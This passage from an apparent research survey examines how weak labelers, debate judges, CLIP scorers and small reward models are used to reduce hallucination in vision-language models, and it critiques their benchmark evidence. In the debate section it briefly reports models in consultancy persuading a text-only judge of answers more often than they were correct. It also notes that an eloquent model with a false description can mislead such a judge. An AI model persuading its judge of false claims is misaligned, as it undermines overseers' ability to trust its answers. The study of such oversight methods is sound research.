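Yu and colleagues conclude that the method makes a model more trustworthy without sacrificing its performance on other tasks, and they base this on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions. Xiong and colleagues compared training methods for LLaVA 1.5 7B and found the same gain on MMStar but losses elsewhere. On MME, a yes/no test, the RLAIF-V model's perception score fell from 1,510.7 to 1,362.7 after training, and its cognition score fell from 348.2 to 302.9. Its score on MM-Vet, which combines skills such as recognition, reading and mathematics, fell from 31.1 to 26.7. The other four methods left the MME perception score between 1,500 and 1,525 and did not lower the MM-Vet score, so preference training does not inevitably cause such losses.

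Part of the loss may come from the trained model answering "no" more often. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) found that the published RLAIF-V version of LLaVA 1.5 7B was 3.4 to 5.6 points less accurate on POPE than the original model. Lee then shifted the original model's balance between "yes" and "no" until it answered "yes" as often as the trained one. This change alone brought its accuracy to within 0.8 points of the trained model's. However, Wang, Liao and colleagues reported a slightly higher POPE score for this student after training on the RLAIF-V data, so the loss may depend on the training run or the metric.

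AMBER rewards the same habit, because the correct answer to all its questions about the existence of objects is "no". In Han and colleagues' comparison, the RLAIF-V model's F1 on these questions was 94.9, against 83.3 for the original model. But its accuracy on questions about relations was 51.4%, close to guessing, against 73.9% for the original. Some of the gain on AMBER in the table above therefore probably comes from a change in how readily the student answers "no". This change would also help explain the lower MME scores, while a multiple-choice test like MMStar would not reveal it. The change can't explain the loss on MM-Vet, whose questions are open-ended.

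### Errors of omission

Claim checking cannot detect what an answer leaves out. "A man is on a pier" would score 0 and beat all three of the invented answers above. The length filter is meant to prevent this, but it only counts words. A student can pad its answer without risking a rejection by mentioning the same object again or by remarking on a peaceful atmosphere, since the splitter ignores opinions.

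Lee's measurements fit this worry. On 500 COCO images, the RLAIF-V model's descriptions were slightly longer than the original model's (93.4 words against 89.7) but named fewer kinds of object (an average of 2.2 against 3.2). Recall fell from 80.5% to 68.4%. Forcing the model to write more recovered only 2% of the lost recall, because the extra text mostly repeated objects it had already named.

To test how much of the improvement came from naming fewer objects, Lee made the original model stop earlier by raising the score of its end-of-answer token until its recall matched the trained model's. Early stopping reproduced 61% of the 11-point drop in CHAIRi. At equal recall, the RLAIF-V model was still 4.3 points better, and 5.0 points better on a second set of 500 images. On AMBER, where the trained model had lost much less coverage, early stopping reproduced only 20% of the improvement. The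 training therefore made the student's claims more accurate, but by less than the usual rates suggest. The large drop on Object HalBench, which also counts COCO objects, probably comes partly from naming fewer objects too.

One reply is that the scoring rule can account for coverage. Han and colleagues tried this by requiring the preferred answer to contain at least as many claims as the rejected one. With this rule, their self-labeled student named 57.8% of the annotated objects on AMBER, compared with 50.2% without it and 51.0% before training. It hallucinated in 25.9% of its descriptions, compared with 10.3% without the rule and 36.4% before training. The student therefore improved on both measures. The rule also eliminated 53% of the preference pairs, so the smaller reduction in hallucination may be partly due to having less data. But such a rule only counts claims. To identify missing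 objects, the labeler would have to describe the image itself, which proponents of weak labelers assume it does badly.

### The model that splits the answers

A further objection is that the labeler doesn't work alone. In RLAIF-V, a text-only model, Llama 3 8B, splits the answers and writes the questions. It learned both tasks from 2,000 examples per task, generated by the much larger Llama 3 70B. If a pipeline with a weak labeler depends on a strong model elsewhere, its success may not be due to weak supervision.

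The splitter never receives the image, however, so it can't give the student or the labeler information about what the image shows. It could still influence the labels by distorting a claim, leaving one out, or producing several claims about one invented object, which would then count as several errors. A strong splitter seems unnecessary, at least for objects. Han and colleagues extracted the nouns from the descriptions, following AMBER's procedure, and inserted them into a fixed question. This was enough to cut the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination from 29.4% to 12.5%. They used GPT-4 to extract claims about attributes and relations, which are harder to separate from their context. The objection is therefore stronger for these claims, which are also harder to check.

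### Later uses of the method

Developers have since used claim checking in finished products, though not to test weak labelers. *MiniCPM-V* (2024) describes models small enough to run on a phone and uses the same labelers as *RLAIF-V*. OmniLMM 12B checked the claims of MiniCPM-V 2.0, and LLaVA-NeXT 34B checked those of its successor, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Both labelers were larger than their students. The final dataset had only 6,000 preference pairs from 3,000 images.

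Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MiniCPM-V 4.5*, extended the method to video and also used claim checks to filter long examples of reasoning before an earlier stage of training. Their 8-billion-parameter model hallucinated in 9.3% of its Object HalBench responses, compared with 17.0% for the much larger Qwen2.5-VL 72B. They credit the RLAIF-V stage, but the two finished models differ in many other ways. They also don't name the labeler in their account of the stage, so the result doesn't show how weak a labeler can be.

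### Debate before a judge that cannot see

Another way to make the judge's task easier is to have stronger models argue in front of it. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) uses pairs of vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters each, and a judge that can read text but can't process images. The two models answer a question about an image, and if their answers differ, each defends its own for two rounds. The judge receives the question, both models' descriptions of the image and the transcript. It rates each premise for relevance, acceptability and credibility, keeps those with top ratings, and checks whether they are consistent with the same debater's description before choosing an answer.

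When the models disagreed, the judge was right more often than the models were. Molmo-7B-O, the weakest of the four debaters, was right in 30.7% of its disagreements, while the judge was right in 59.3% of the debates that involved it. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the strongest, the figures were 55.0% and 60.5%. Adhikari and Lapata also tested consultancy, in which a single model tries to convince the same judge and answers its questions. The judge was less accurate in consultancy, at 46.5% with Molmo-7B-O and 59.9% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and most models convinced it far more often than they were right. In debates, the models' success at convincing the judge matched their accuracy more closely, apparently because an opponent that can see the image makes it harder to get away with a false claim.

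The verdicts were also useful for training. Adhikari and Lapata extracted the judge's reasoning and fine-tuned two students to reproduce it, each time testing them on a dataset they had not trained on. The average accuracy of LLaVA 1.5 7B, which had not taken part in the debates, rose from 45.3% to 52.1%. LLaVA-OneVision 7B, one of the debaters, improved from 63.2% to 67.5%. With reasoning from consultancy instead, LLaVA 1.5 got slightly worse (43.4%) and LLaVA-OneVision improved less (65.0%).

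This is weak supervision only in the sense that the judge cannot see the images. The judge is a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, more than four times the size of either student, and two of the three datasets test mathematics and college-level knowledge, where a strong text model can contribute a lot. The students also imitated text the judge wrote, so some of the improvement may be ordinary distillation of reasoning ability. The datasets measure whether questions are answered correctly, and none measures hallucination in descriptions.

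Claim checking also has an advantage over debate in detecting hallucinations, because a labeler in RLAIF-V looks at the image, while a blind judge can only test whether a debater's description is coherent. Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model with a false description can mislead such a judge. If both debaters make the same mistake, they don't disagree and no debate takes place. This may often happen with hallucinations of common objects, since models trained on similar captions tend to associate the same objects with the same scenes.

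## The view that an image-text scorer sees what the student misses

A labeler trained on the same kind of captions as its student may associate the same objects with the same scenes, in which case it will confirm the student's errors. A contrastive scorer such as CLIP is less likely to do this. It generates no text, so it has no earlier words, such as "a plate of food", that could lead it to add a fork that isn't there. It is usually far smaller than the student, but Ouali and colleagues point out that it was trained on hundreds of millions of image-text pairs, unlike the open vision-language models of the time. It should therefore make different errors from the student and be able to correct some of the student's.

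Even when the scorer and the student make different errors, training on the scorer's labels could introduce more mistakes than it removes if the scorer is wrong more often than the student.

### How a scorer compares a text with an image

CLIP has two encoders. One converts the image into a vector u, and the other converts the text into a vector v of the same length. The score is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

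cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. Real captions score much lower, often around 0.3, and researchers usually multiply the score by 100.

CLIP learns from batches of captioned images. Training raises each image's score with its own caption and lowers its scores with the other captions in the batch. Those other captions mostly describe quite different scenes, so a caption about a dog on grass will beat captions about kitchens and buses whether the dog is sitting or standing. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) attributes some of CLIP's weaknesses to the training loss, which lets the model ignore any words it doesn't need to find the right image.

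Long texts are also a problem, because CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens. In their work on judges built from Qwen3-VL, Li and colleagues used a CLIP model to score 22,000 web captions and corrupted copies of them. The captions averaged 150 words, and in 43% of the pairs the corrupted detail came after the 77-token limit, so both versions got the same score. LLaVA 1.5 7B's descriptions of COCO images are about 90 words long, which is usually over the limit too.

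### The student's mistakes under CLIP

For the preliminary test mentioned earlier, Ouali and colleagues had GPT-4 insert three kinds of error into each of 1,000 captions. In one example, the true caption describes a black dog in an orange vest standing on grass. GPT-4 added a small orange ball (an existence error), made the dog dark brown (an attribute error) and changed standing to sitting (a relation error). LLaVA 1.5 7B assigned a higher probability to the false caption in 61 existence cases, 76 attribute cases and 119 relation cases. CLIP ranked the true caption higher in 83% of those existence cases and in at least 59% of the cases in each of the other two groups.

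The figure for existence errors is good, but 59% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the sampling error on so few cases is about five points. The test also excludes the cases the student got right. If CLIP's accuracy on existence errors were 83% across all 1,000 cases, it would correct about 51 of the student's 61 mistakes but make about 160 new ones among the other 939. The probe is therefore evidence that CLIP makes different errors from the student, but not that it makes fewer. A scorer like this could still be a useful labeler if researchers kept only the pairs on which it is most reliable.

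### How CLIP-DPO builds its pairs

Most of the work in CLIP-DPO is this kind of filtering. Ouali and colleagues start from 2.9 million images already in the training data of MobileVLM-v2, a family of small vision-language models. The MobileVLM models caption each image in response to five prompts. A variant of Mistral 7B, a text-only language model, then uses the captions to write two questions per image, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one.

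A CLIP model called DFN ViT-H/14 scores every caption against its image. Captions of images that contain text tend to score highest, so Ouali and colleagues first reduce the number of such images. They then discard captions that score below a common threshold, such as 28, and also long captions, because CLIP was trained mainly on short ones. From each image's remaining captions, they keep the pair of similar length whose scores differ most, provided the difference is more than about 2 points. The higher-scoring caption becomes the preferred answer.

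The questions go through a separate filter. "What is the central focus of the image?" scored 15.0 and was too generic to keep, while a question about the type of market in the picture scored 26.7 and stayed. A program then joins the question and its correct answer into a rough caption, which must also score well. The final dataset has 750,000 pairs, of which 700,000 are captions and 50,000 are answers to questions.

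The 2-point threshold probably makes the labels more reliable, but it also limits what the student can learn from them. In Li and colleagues' measurements, corrupting details lowered the median score by only 0.9 points, from 30.3 to 29.4, and at most about a quarter of the pairs differed by 0.8 points or more. They used a smaller CLIP model whose scores may be on a somewhat different scale. Still, a pair of captions that differ in one color or number would seldom pass the filter. The pairs that do pass are likely to differ in their main subject or in several details at once.

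A caption may also score higher because it is more specific rather than more truthful. In one published pair, the preferred caption mentions an Apple computer and a laptop on a desk, and the rejected one mentions a laptop and a desktop computer. Both could be true of the same photograph. Training on this pair rewards naming the brand, which is useful but has little to do with hallucination.

### Results on AMBER

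Ouali and colleagues trained four students on these pairs. In the table, higher is better except for CHAIR and the share of descriptions with a hallucination, where lower is better.

| Student | CHAIR | Descriptions with a hallucination (%) | Cover (%) | F1 on yes/no questions | AMBER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 7.8 → 3.7 | 36.4 → 16.6 | 51.0 → 47.8 | 74.7 → 82.9 | 83.5 → 89.6 |
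| MobileVLM-v2 1.7B | 3.8 → 4.2 | 8.9 → 10.8 | 39.6 → 38.9 | 66.5 → 74.9 | 81.4 → 85.3 |
| MobileVLM-v2 3B | 4.8 → 4.7 | 11.1 → 13.1 | 38.7 → 41.5 | 76.7 → 80.3 | 86.0 → 87.8 |
| MobileVLM-v2 7B | 4.4 → 4.0 | 10.4 → 10.1 | 38.9 → 38.0 | 74.1 → 80.5 | 84.9 → 88.3 |

Only LLaVA 1.5 clearly improved at describing images. Its CHAIR fell by more than half, while it mentioned only slightly fewer of the annotated objects. HA-DPO, an earlier method that used GPT-4 to build its pairs, had lowered this student's CHAIR only to 7.2 and cut its coverage to 33.6%. The two smaller MobileVLM models hallucinated in more of their descriptions after training. For the 3B model this may be because it described more, but the 1.7B model described slightly less and still got worse.

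The MobileVLM models had less room to improve, since they mention fewer objects and make fewer errors to begin with. Their small gains are still odd, because they had written the captions themselves. The RLAIF-V experiments suggest that a student learns best from its own answers, yet LLaVA 1.5 gained the most here and had written none of the captions. It may have picked up some of the MobileVLM models' more cautious style, but that can't be the whole explanation, because its coverage stayed well above theirs.

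All four students improved on the yes/no questions, which account for most of the rise in the AMBER score. For LLaVA 1.5, F1 contributed 4.1 of the 6.1 points. Its precision fell from 93.2 to 84.4 and its recall rose from 62.4 to 81.5. Together with its accuracy, these figures imply that it answered "no" to about 44% of the questions before training and 64% after. The correct answer to about two thirds of AMBER's questions is "no", so this shift would raise the score even if the student had become no better at telling true claims from false ones. On POPE, where half of the objects are present, LLaVA 1.5 scored 85.9 before training and 85.8 after, and none of the MobileVLM models' scores changed by more than 0.6 points.

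Ouali and colleagues consider the students' other abilities largely intact, and on average they are, but there were some clear losses. LLaVA 1.5 fell from 62.0% to 59.3% on GQA, a test of reasoning about everyday scenes, and from 58.2% to 56.4% on TextVQA, which requires reading text in images. MobileVLM 1.7B lost 4.3 points on TextVQA. The two larger MobileVLM models lost almost nothing on either test, and all four students improved on a set of science questions. In a separate check, the trained students were also better at naming the main object in an image.

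### What contrastive scorers get wrong

An obvious objection is that contrastive scorers recognize the things in a picture but are poor at telling how the words of a caption fit together. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reviews the evidence. Each example in the Winoground test has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, and CLIP-style models match them only slightly better than chance. Other tests show similar problems with spatial relations, counting and negation.

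Image-text scorers handle negation very poorly. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* found that CLIP's accuracy on negated objects is roughly 100% minus its accuracy on the same objects without negation, as one would expect if the model ignored the word "no". In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 79,000 examples, on which many models performed at chance. One cause is that negation is rare in the training data, appearing in at most 0.7% of captions according to *Not Just What's There* (2026). Scorers have trouble with counting for a similar reason. People who write captions count two or three objects but write "a group of" for larger numbers, and scorers are also worse at larger numbers. Scorers also do worse with "left" and "right" than with "on" and "under".

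Newer scorers have the same difficulties, but to a lesser degree. *CompoSET* (2026) tests models on captions that differ by a single edit. On the four measures where guessing would score 50%, an older CLIP model (L/14) scored between 49.9% and 79.5%. The SO400M version of SigLIP 2, a recent alternative to CLIP, scored between 54.3% and 84.3%. On one of the stricter measures, where guessing would score 16.7%, no listed version of CLIP or SigLIP reached 5%. Scores so far below chance suggest that the models systematically favor the wrong match, which would be worse in a labeler than random noise.

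How much these weaknesses matter depends on what the labeler compares. Two sampled captions rarely contain the same words in a different order, and captions rarely deny anything, so weaknesses with word order and negation do little harm in CLIP-DPO. They would do a lot of harm if a scorer had to label answers such as "No, there is no bench". Errors with numbers and relations matter more because students often get these wrong in ordinary descriptions. In the probe, relation errors were the most common mistake, and CLIP corrected a smaller share of them than of existence errors.

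Proponents can reply that the errors a scorer detects are more useful than those it misses. Results from Li and colleagues give this some support. They trained one judge on corrupted captions that CLIP scored lower than the originals, and another on corrupted captions that CLIP scored about the same as the originals. The first judge did better on hallucination (78.4% against 72.0%) but worse on reasoning (56.8% against 63.4%). However, CLIP missed many of the errors in the second set only because they came late in a long caption, so the comparison provides little evidence about errors in relations or numbers as such.

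Further training can also fix some of these weaknesses. The method in *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) raised CLIP's accuracy by 21.9 points on word order, 14.4 on relations and 5.8 on attributes. Retraining has helped less with spatial relations. In *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions* (2025), the original CLIP scored 41.0 on a set of spatial tests, and five retrained versions scored between 39.8 and 43.9. The length problem looks easier to solve, since *Long Story Short* (2025) reports that SigLIP retrieves images from long captions about as well as models trained for that purpose.

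Another option is a larger scorer. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests models including Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, which compares images and texts in a similar way but has 8 billion parameters. A model of that size is as large as many students, so even if it labels better, it is not a small labeler.

### Labels that did not come from CLIP

Another objection is that CLIP did not produce all the labels in CLIP-DPO. For the 50,000 question-answer pairs, Mistral 7B decided which answer was correct, and CLIP only removed doubtful cases. These pairs make up 7% of the data, but they could have had a larger effect on the yes/no questions, where most of the gain on AMBER occurred. Ouali and colleagues' ablations varied the loss function and the scorer but did not separate the effect of these pairs from that of the pairs CLIP labeled.

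This weakens the case for CLIP more than the case for small labelers in general. Mistral 7B wrote its answers from the MobileVLM models' captions without receiving the images, so these pairs contain no visual knowledge from a stronger model. If the pairs produced part of the gain, that part would still come from small models, though not from CLIP.

### Scores combined with the student's own probabilities

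Later methods have used contrastive scorers in more limited roles. Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, combine CLIP's score with the student's own probability. Their method, CSR, builds each answer one sentence at a time. The student proposes several candidates for the next sentence s, and each receives the reward

R(s) = λ · max(100 · cos(u, v), 0) + (1 − λ) · P(s)

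where v is the vector for the sentence, P(s) is the probability that the student gives to it, and λ is 0.9. The method continues from the highest- and lowest-scoring sentences. When the answers are complete, it adds up their rewards and makes a preference pair of the best and the worst. New text is limited to 74 tokens so that it fits into CLIP. The student then trains on the pairs with DPO, and the cycle repeats twice.

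The CLIP model in CSR uses the same type of image encoder as the student, so it is unlikely to detect anything the student's encoder misses. Its advantage is that it compares the visual features with the text directly, without a language model. If such a scorer helps, the student must have had the information and failed to use it.

Over three rounds, the share of LLaVA 1.5 7B's descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 48.8% to 21.0%. For the 13-billion-parameter version, it fell from 48.3% to 28.0%. That improvement did not come from shorter descriptions, since they grew from 90 to 108 words. Unlike CLIP-DPO, the method caused no loss on GQA. It helped Vila 7B much less, lowering its rate from 31.0% to 28.0%.

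CLIP accounts for only part of these results. When Zhou and colleagues had LLaVA 1.5 choose between its own answers without CLIP, the rate fell to 24.0% for the 7B student and 37.0% for the 13B student. Adding CLIP lowered it by another 3 points for the 7B student and 9 for the 13B. Their ablation shows how much the CLIP score depends on being combined with the student's own probabilities. The 7B student's average over all benchmarks was 66.6 before training, 68.5 with its own probabilities as the only reward, 67.5 with the CLIP score alone, and 72.4 with both.

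Earlier work on captioning suggests why the CLIP score does so poorly alone. In *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024), models trained to maximize a CLIP-based score repeated words and produced ungrammatical captions, since a list of matching words can score as well as a sentence. The student's own probability penalizes such text. CLIP-DPO avoids the problem by taking both captions in a pair from a model that already writes fluently.

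### Scores that correct or weight existing labels

*Efficient Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses CLIP to correct preference labels obtained without a labeler. The method deliberately induces hallucinations in the student by drawing each token from the mixture (1 − h) · p₁ + h · p₀, where p₁ and p₀ are the next-token probabilities with and without the image. The larger h is, the less the image affects the answer. Two answers generated with different values of h form a pair, and the one with the lower h is initially labeled as preferred. CLIP then scores every sentence of both answers, and the method swaps the labels if the rejected answer has the higher average score.

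This method cut the share of LLaVA 1.5 13B's Object HalBench responses containing a hallucination from 51.6% to 9.4%. On a new set of 150 difficult images, GPT-4o rated the model's descriptions higher than before on both precision and recall. The student is some thirty times larger than its scorer, but only part of the improvement came from the scorer, because most of the labels came from the way the answers were produced. Deng and colleagues found a substantial gain even without CLIP, a further gain when they used it to remove suspicious pairs, and another when they swapped those pairs instead. They also trained separate students on ten subsets of the data and highlighted the best, so the headline figure is probably somewhat optimistic.

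*DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) keeps the existing labels and uses CLIP to estimate how difficult each pair is. Its 180,000 pairs come from an existing dataset whose rejected answers contain deliberately induced errors. CLIP scores both answers in a pair, and a large difference between the scores marks the pair as easy. LLaVA 1.5 7B provides a second estimate from the probabilities it gives to the two answers. The method rescales both estimates to between 0 and 1, averages them with weights that depend on how often each model prefers the correct answer, and adds 1. The result multiplies β in the DPO loss, so that easy pairs change the student less. CLIP was more accurate than LLaVA 1.5 on captions but less accurate on answers to questions.

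For LLaVA 1.5 7B, ordinary DPO on these pairs hardly changed the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination (36.4% before and 35.7% after) and lowered GQA accuracy from 62.0% to 45.3%. Weights from CLIP alone reduced the hallucination rate to 31.9%, and weights from LLaVA 1.5 alone reduced it to 29.9%. Using both reduced it to 28.0% and brought GQA accuracy back up to 59.8%. The newer LLaVA-OneVision 7B hallucinated in 41.3% of its Object HalBench responses before training, 34.3% after ordinary DPO, and 28.0% after DPO with both weights. An 8-billion-parameter CLIP model gave better results than the usual small one in one combination and worse results in another.

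These methods differ on which pairs are best. CLIP-DPO keeps the pair with the largest difference in score for each image, while Deng and colleagues had the best results with moderate differences. When Qiu and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 7B separately on four equal parts of their data, the quarter with the largest CLIP differences led to a hallucination rate of 52.7% on Object HalBench, against 41.3% for the quarter with the smallest. The likely reason is that the methods use the score differently. In CLIP-DPO, the score is the only evidence for the label on a caption pair, so when the difference is small, the label may well be wrong. The other two methods already have a label from the way the answers were made, so they can use harder pairs. Relying on a weak scorer for the labels therefore favors the pairs from which the student learns least.

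### Recent uses and a missing control

Researchers still use CLIP scores as rewards, but mostly as one part of a larger system. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) splits a description of a video into sentences and rewards each for its similarity to the best-matching frames. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026) reports that the unmodified CLIP model from LLaVA 1.5 did worse as a scorer on AMBER's descriptions than a small reward model trained to detect hallucinations.

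An experiment by Li and colleagues raises the question of whether the gains from these methods come from their preference labels. They trained a current model, Qwen3-VL 2B, with DPO on pairs of its own answers, and in one run they chose the preferred answer at random. The share of COCO captions with a hallucinated object still fell from 44.6% to 41.2%, about as much as with labels from automatic checks (41.4%). The share of object mentions that were false fell from 8.3% to 7.3% with the checked labels but barely changed with random ones (8.2%). A three-point effect is far too small to explain the results for LLaVA 1.5, but it is as large as the whole improvement that CSR achieved with Vila 7B. The ablations of CLIP-DPO, CSR and Deng and colleagues' method do not include a run with random labels.

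## The view that a small model trained to judge can supervise a much larger one

CLIP was trained to match captions with pictures, and its ability to judge answers is a by-product of that training. Researchers can also train a small vision-language model specifically to judge. The argument for this is that judging is a separate skill that a model learns from examples of good and bad answers, not just by growing larger or describing images better. If so, a small model trained to judge could do it better than a large general model, even one that wrote the answers being judged.

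For this view to hold, the small model must judge well, and the large model must improve when it trains on those judgments, in particular by hallucinating less.

### Whether judging is a separate skill

A model that answers questions well does not necessarily judge answers well. *VILBENCH* (Tu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested seven vision-language models as judges. GPT-4o wrote 16 solutions to each question, and each model chose among them by scoring either the whole solution or every step. Models that answered well tended to be better at scoring whole solutions, but answering ability had almost no correlation with step-by-step scoring. GPT-4o, the strongest of the seven, did poorly at both kinds of scoring, possibly because it rates most answers too highly. Seven models are very few for a correlation, but *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) also found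 large models to be mediocre judges. The best commercial models of the time agreed with only 72% of expert verdicts on its 5,211 answer pairs.

Training a model to solve problems can also fail to make it better at judging answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, tested four versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that had further training in solving visual reasoning problems. The original model averaged 61.3% on two judging benchmarks, while the four versions averaged between 32.3% and 59.8%. Training the original model on 40,000 preference judgments instead raised its average to 68.1%.

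But training the model to judge also made it better at answering questions. Its average rose from 58.6 to 60.7 on seven tests of perception and general question answering, and from 42.1 to 45.8 on nine tests of image reasoning. The two skills are therefore only partly separate, although training a model to answer can damage its judgment. If a labeler starts out weaker than its student, learning to judge may narrow the gap.

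### How LLaVA-Critic learned to judge

Xiong and colleagues trained their LLaVA-Critic judges from the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-OneVision. The training data consist of 113,000 judgments about 46,000 images, and GPT-4o or GPT-4V made most of the judgments. Each judgment comes with a written reason, and the judges learn to produce both. GPT-4o wrote the reasons for all the answer pairs, including those where people had chosen the better answer. The instructions for grading single answers came from seven benchmarks, including MMHal-Bench, but the training images and questions did not.

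The table compares the judges before and after this training. The first column of results gives the correlation between the judge's ratings of single answers and GPT-4o's. The other two give the share of answer pairs, excluding ties, on which the judge agreed with people.

| Judge | Correlation with GPT-4o | WildVision pairs (%) | MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B, untrained as a judge | 0.364 | 64.0 | 55.0 |
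| LLaVA-Critic 7B | 0.732 | 72.2 | 68.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B, untrained as a judge | 0.634 | 70.8 | 70.1 |
| LLaVA-Critic 72B | 0.754 | 73.6 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | – | 73.4 | 73.6 |

The correlations overstate the small judge's ability because it was trained on GPT-4o's ratings. Measured against human judgments, the trained small model and the untrained large one are about equal. The underlying model also matters. The same training raised the older LLaVA 1.5 7B from 57.6% to only 65.6% on the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs.

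The small judge did best on everyday photographs. On the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs about COCO images, it agreed with people 77.1% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the 72-billion-parameter model before training and 76.2% after. On pairs about charts, it agreed only 48.8% of the time, no better than guessing, while the untrained large model reached 57.0%. This is probably because a small model can already recognize common objects and only has to learn how to judge, but can't read many charts well enough to judge answers about them. Each type of image has only about 400 pairs, so the exact differences are uncertain. Still, the pattern is encouraging for hallucination in ordinary photographs, where many errors involve common objects.

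### A 13-billion-parameter labeler and a 72-billion-parameter student

The closest thing to a direct test, mentioned earlier, is the experiment in which Xiong and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision 72B on the judgments of the LLaVA-RLHF reward model. A reward model is a judge that gives each answer a single number. Sun and colleagues built this one from their own 13-billion-parameter vision-language model, so the student is 5.5 times larger than the labeler. They added a layer that turns the vector for the last token of an answer into a score r, and trained the model on 10,000 human preferences by minimizing

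−log σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) )

This loss is small when the answer people preferred has the higher score. Annotators were told to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations and to consider helpfulness only to break ties. The preferences cost about $3,000 to collect.

Sun and colleagues used their reward model to train models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and did not design it for larger students. In early experiments, it sometimes failed to detect hallucinations, so they gave it a larger language model and a higher-resolution image encoder. They also gave it human captions of the image, which contain facts it might otherwise miss.

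In the experiment by Xiong and colleagues, the student wrote five answers to each question. For comparison, they trained another copy of the student with LLaVA-Critic 72B as the labeler. LLaVA-Critic compared every answer with every other in both orders, since the order can affect a judge's verdict. This makes 20 comparisons per question. If aₖᵢ is the score of answer i relative to answer k, the total for answer i is

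rᵢ = Σₖ aₖᵢ − Σₖ aᵢₖ

where k runs over the other four answers. The first sum is large when answer i scores well against the others, and the second is large when they score well against it. The answers with the highest and lowest totals became a preference pair. After training on these pairs with DPO, the student wrote new answers, and the process ran for three rounds in all.

The table shows the results for both labelers. The recovered share is the gain with the reward model divided by the gain with LLaVA-Critic 72B, which is the same size as the student.

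| Test | Before training | 13B reward model | LLaVA-Critic 72B | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-in-the-Wild | 93.5 | 103.2 | 104.4 | 89% |
| LLaVA-Wilder | 72.0 | 75.2 | 75.9 | 82% |
| WildVision-Bench | 51.7 | 65.2 | 70.0 | 74% |
| LiveBench | 81.5 | 86.2 | 88.5 | 67% |
| Video Detailed Captioning | 3.60 | 3.85 | 3.86 | 96% |
| MMHal-Bench | 3.61 | 3.67 | 3.77 | 38% |

The smaller labeler produced most of the improvement on the first five tests, which measure general conversation and description. Its recovered share was lowest on MMHal-Bench, the only test of hallucination, but that figure is very uncertain because the test has only 96 questions. The gain of 0.06 in the average rating is about six points in total across the 96 answers. The recovered share would have been about 75% if the grader had rated just two answers three points higher, and about 0% if it had rated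 them three points lower.

The same reward model did much better with a smaller student. It raised the MMHal-Bench rating of LLaVA-OneVision 7B from 3.19 to 4.01, slightly more than LLaVA-Critic 7B did (3.91). Its labels can evidently reduce hallucination in at least some students. It may have been unable to detect the 72-billion-parameter model's remaining errors, but that model also started with a higher rating and had less room to improve. In general conversation, the larger student gained more from the reward model's labels. Its WildVision-Bench score rose by 13.5 points, and the smaller student's by 10.1.

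The recovered shares reflect more than the labeler's size. LLaVA-Critic 72B came from a newer model and had trained on about eleven times as many judgments, including 9,400 of the human preferences collected for LLaVA-RLHF. Its training also included the grading instructions for four of the six tests. These advantages probably lower the reward model's recovered share, so a smaller labeler with equally good training might do better.

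It is also unclear how much of the gain required a good labeler. When the untrained LLaVA-OneVision 7B judged its own answers, its score on LLaVA-in-the-Wild rose by 7.9 points, compared with 6.8 when the reward model judged them. Its MMHal-Bench rating rose to 3.79. Xiong and colleagues did not report a run with an untrained judge for the 72-billion-parameter student, or with random labels for either student.

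General judgments of whole answers may not be the best way to reduce hallucination. In one comparison of methods on LLaVA 1.5 7B, the model's MMHal-Bench rating was 1.94 before training, 1.90 after training with the LLaVA-RLHF reward model, and 2.07 with LLaVA-Critic. Training on RLAIF-V's claim-by-claim checks raised it to 3.04. The RLAIF-V version used more than three times as many prompts and a 34-billion-parameter labeler, but the difference is large even for a test of this size.

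### Judges of reasoning steps

Other small judges have helped much larger models, but only by selecting among finished answers to reasoning problems. These results show that a small judge can recognize a large model's better answers, but not that training on the judge's labels reduces hallucination.

VisualPRM, the 8-billion-parameter judge from Wang, Gao and colleagues, is a process reward model, which means that it scores every step of a solution. To label the steps for its training data, they had a model continue the solution from each step 16 times. The estimated quality of step i is

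mcᵢ = continuations that reach the correct answer / all continuations

and a step counts as correct if mcᵢ is above zero. This procedure needs only questions with known answers, and it produced labels for about 2 million steps.

The labels are quite noisy. If a step is right but only 5% of continuations succeed because the problem is hard, all 16 will fail 44% of the time (0.95¹⁶), and the step will count as wrong. If a step is wrong but the question has four options and the model then guesses at random, at least one of the 16 continuations will be correct 99% of the time, and the step will count as right. This leniency may help explain why only about 10% of the training steps count as wrong. When people checked leading models' solutions to a set of difficult problems, they marked 29% of the steps as wrong, though the problems and models were different. But a stricter threshold made the trained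 judge slightly worse at both finding errors and selecting answers.

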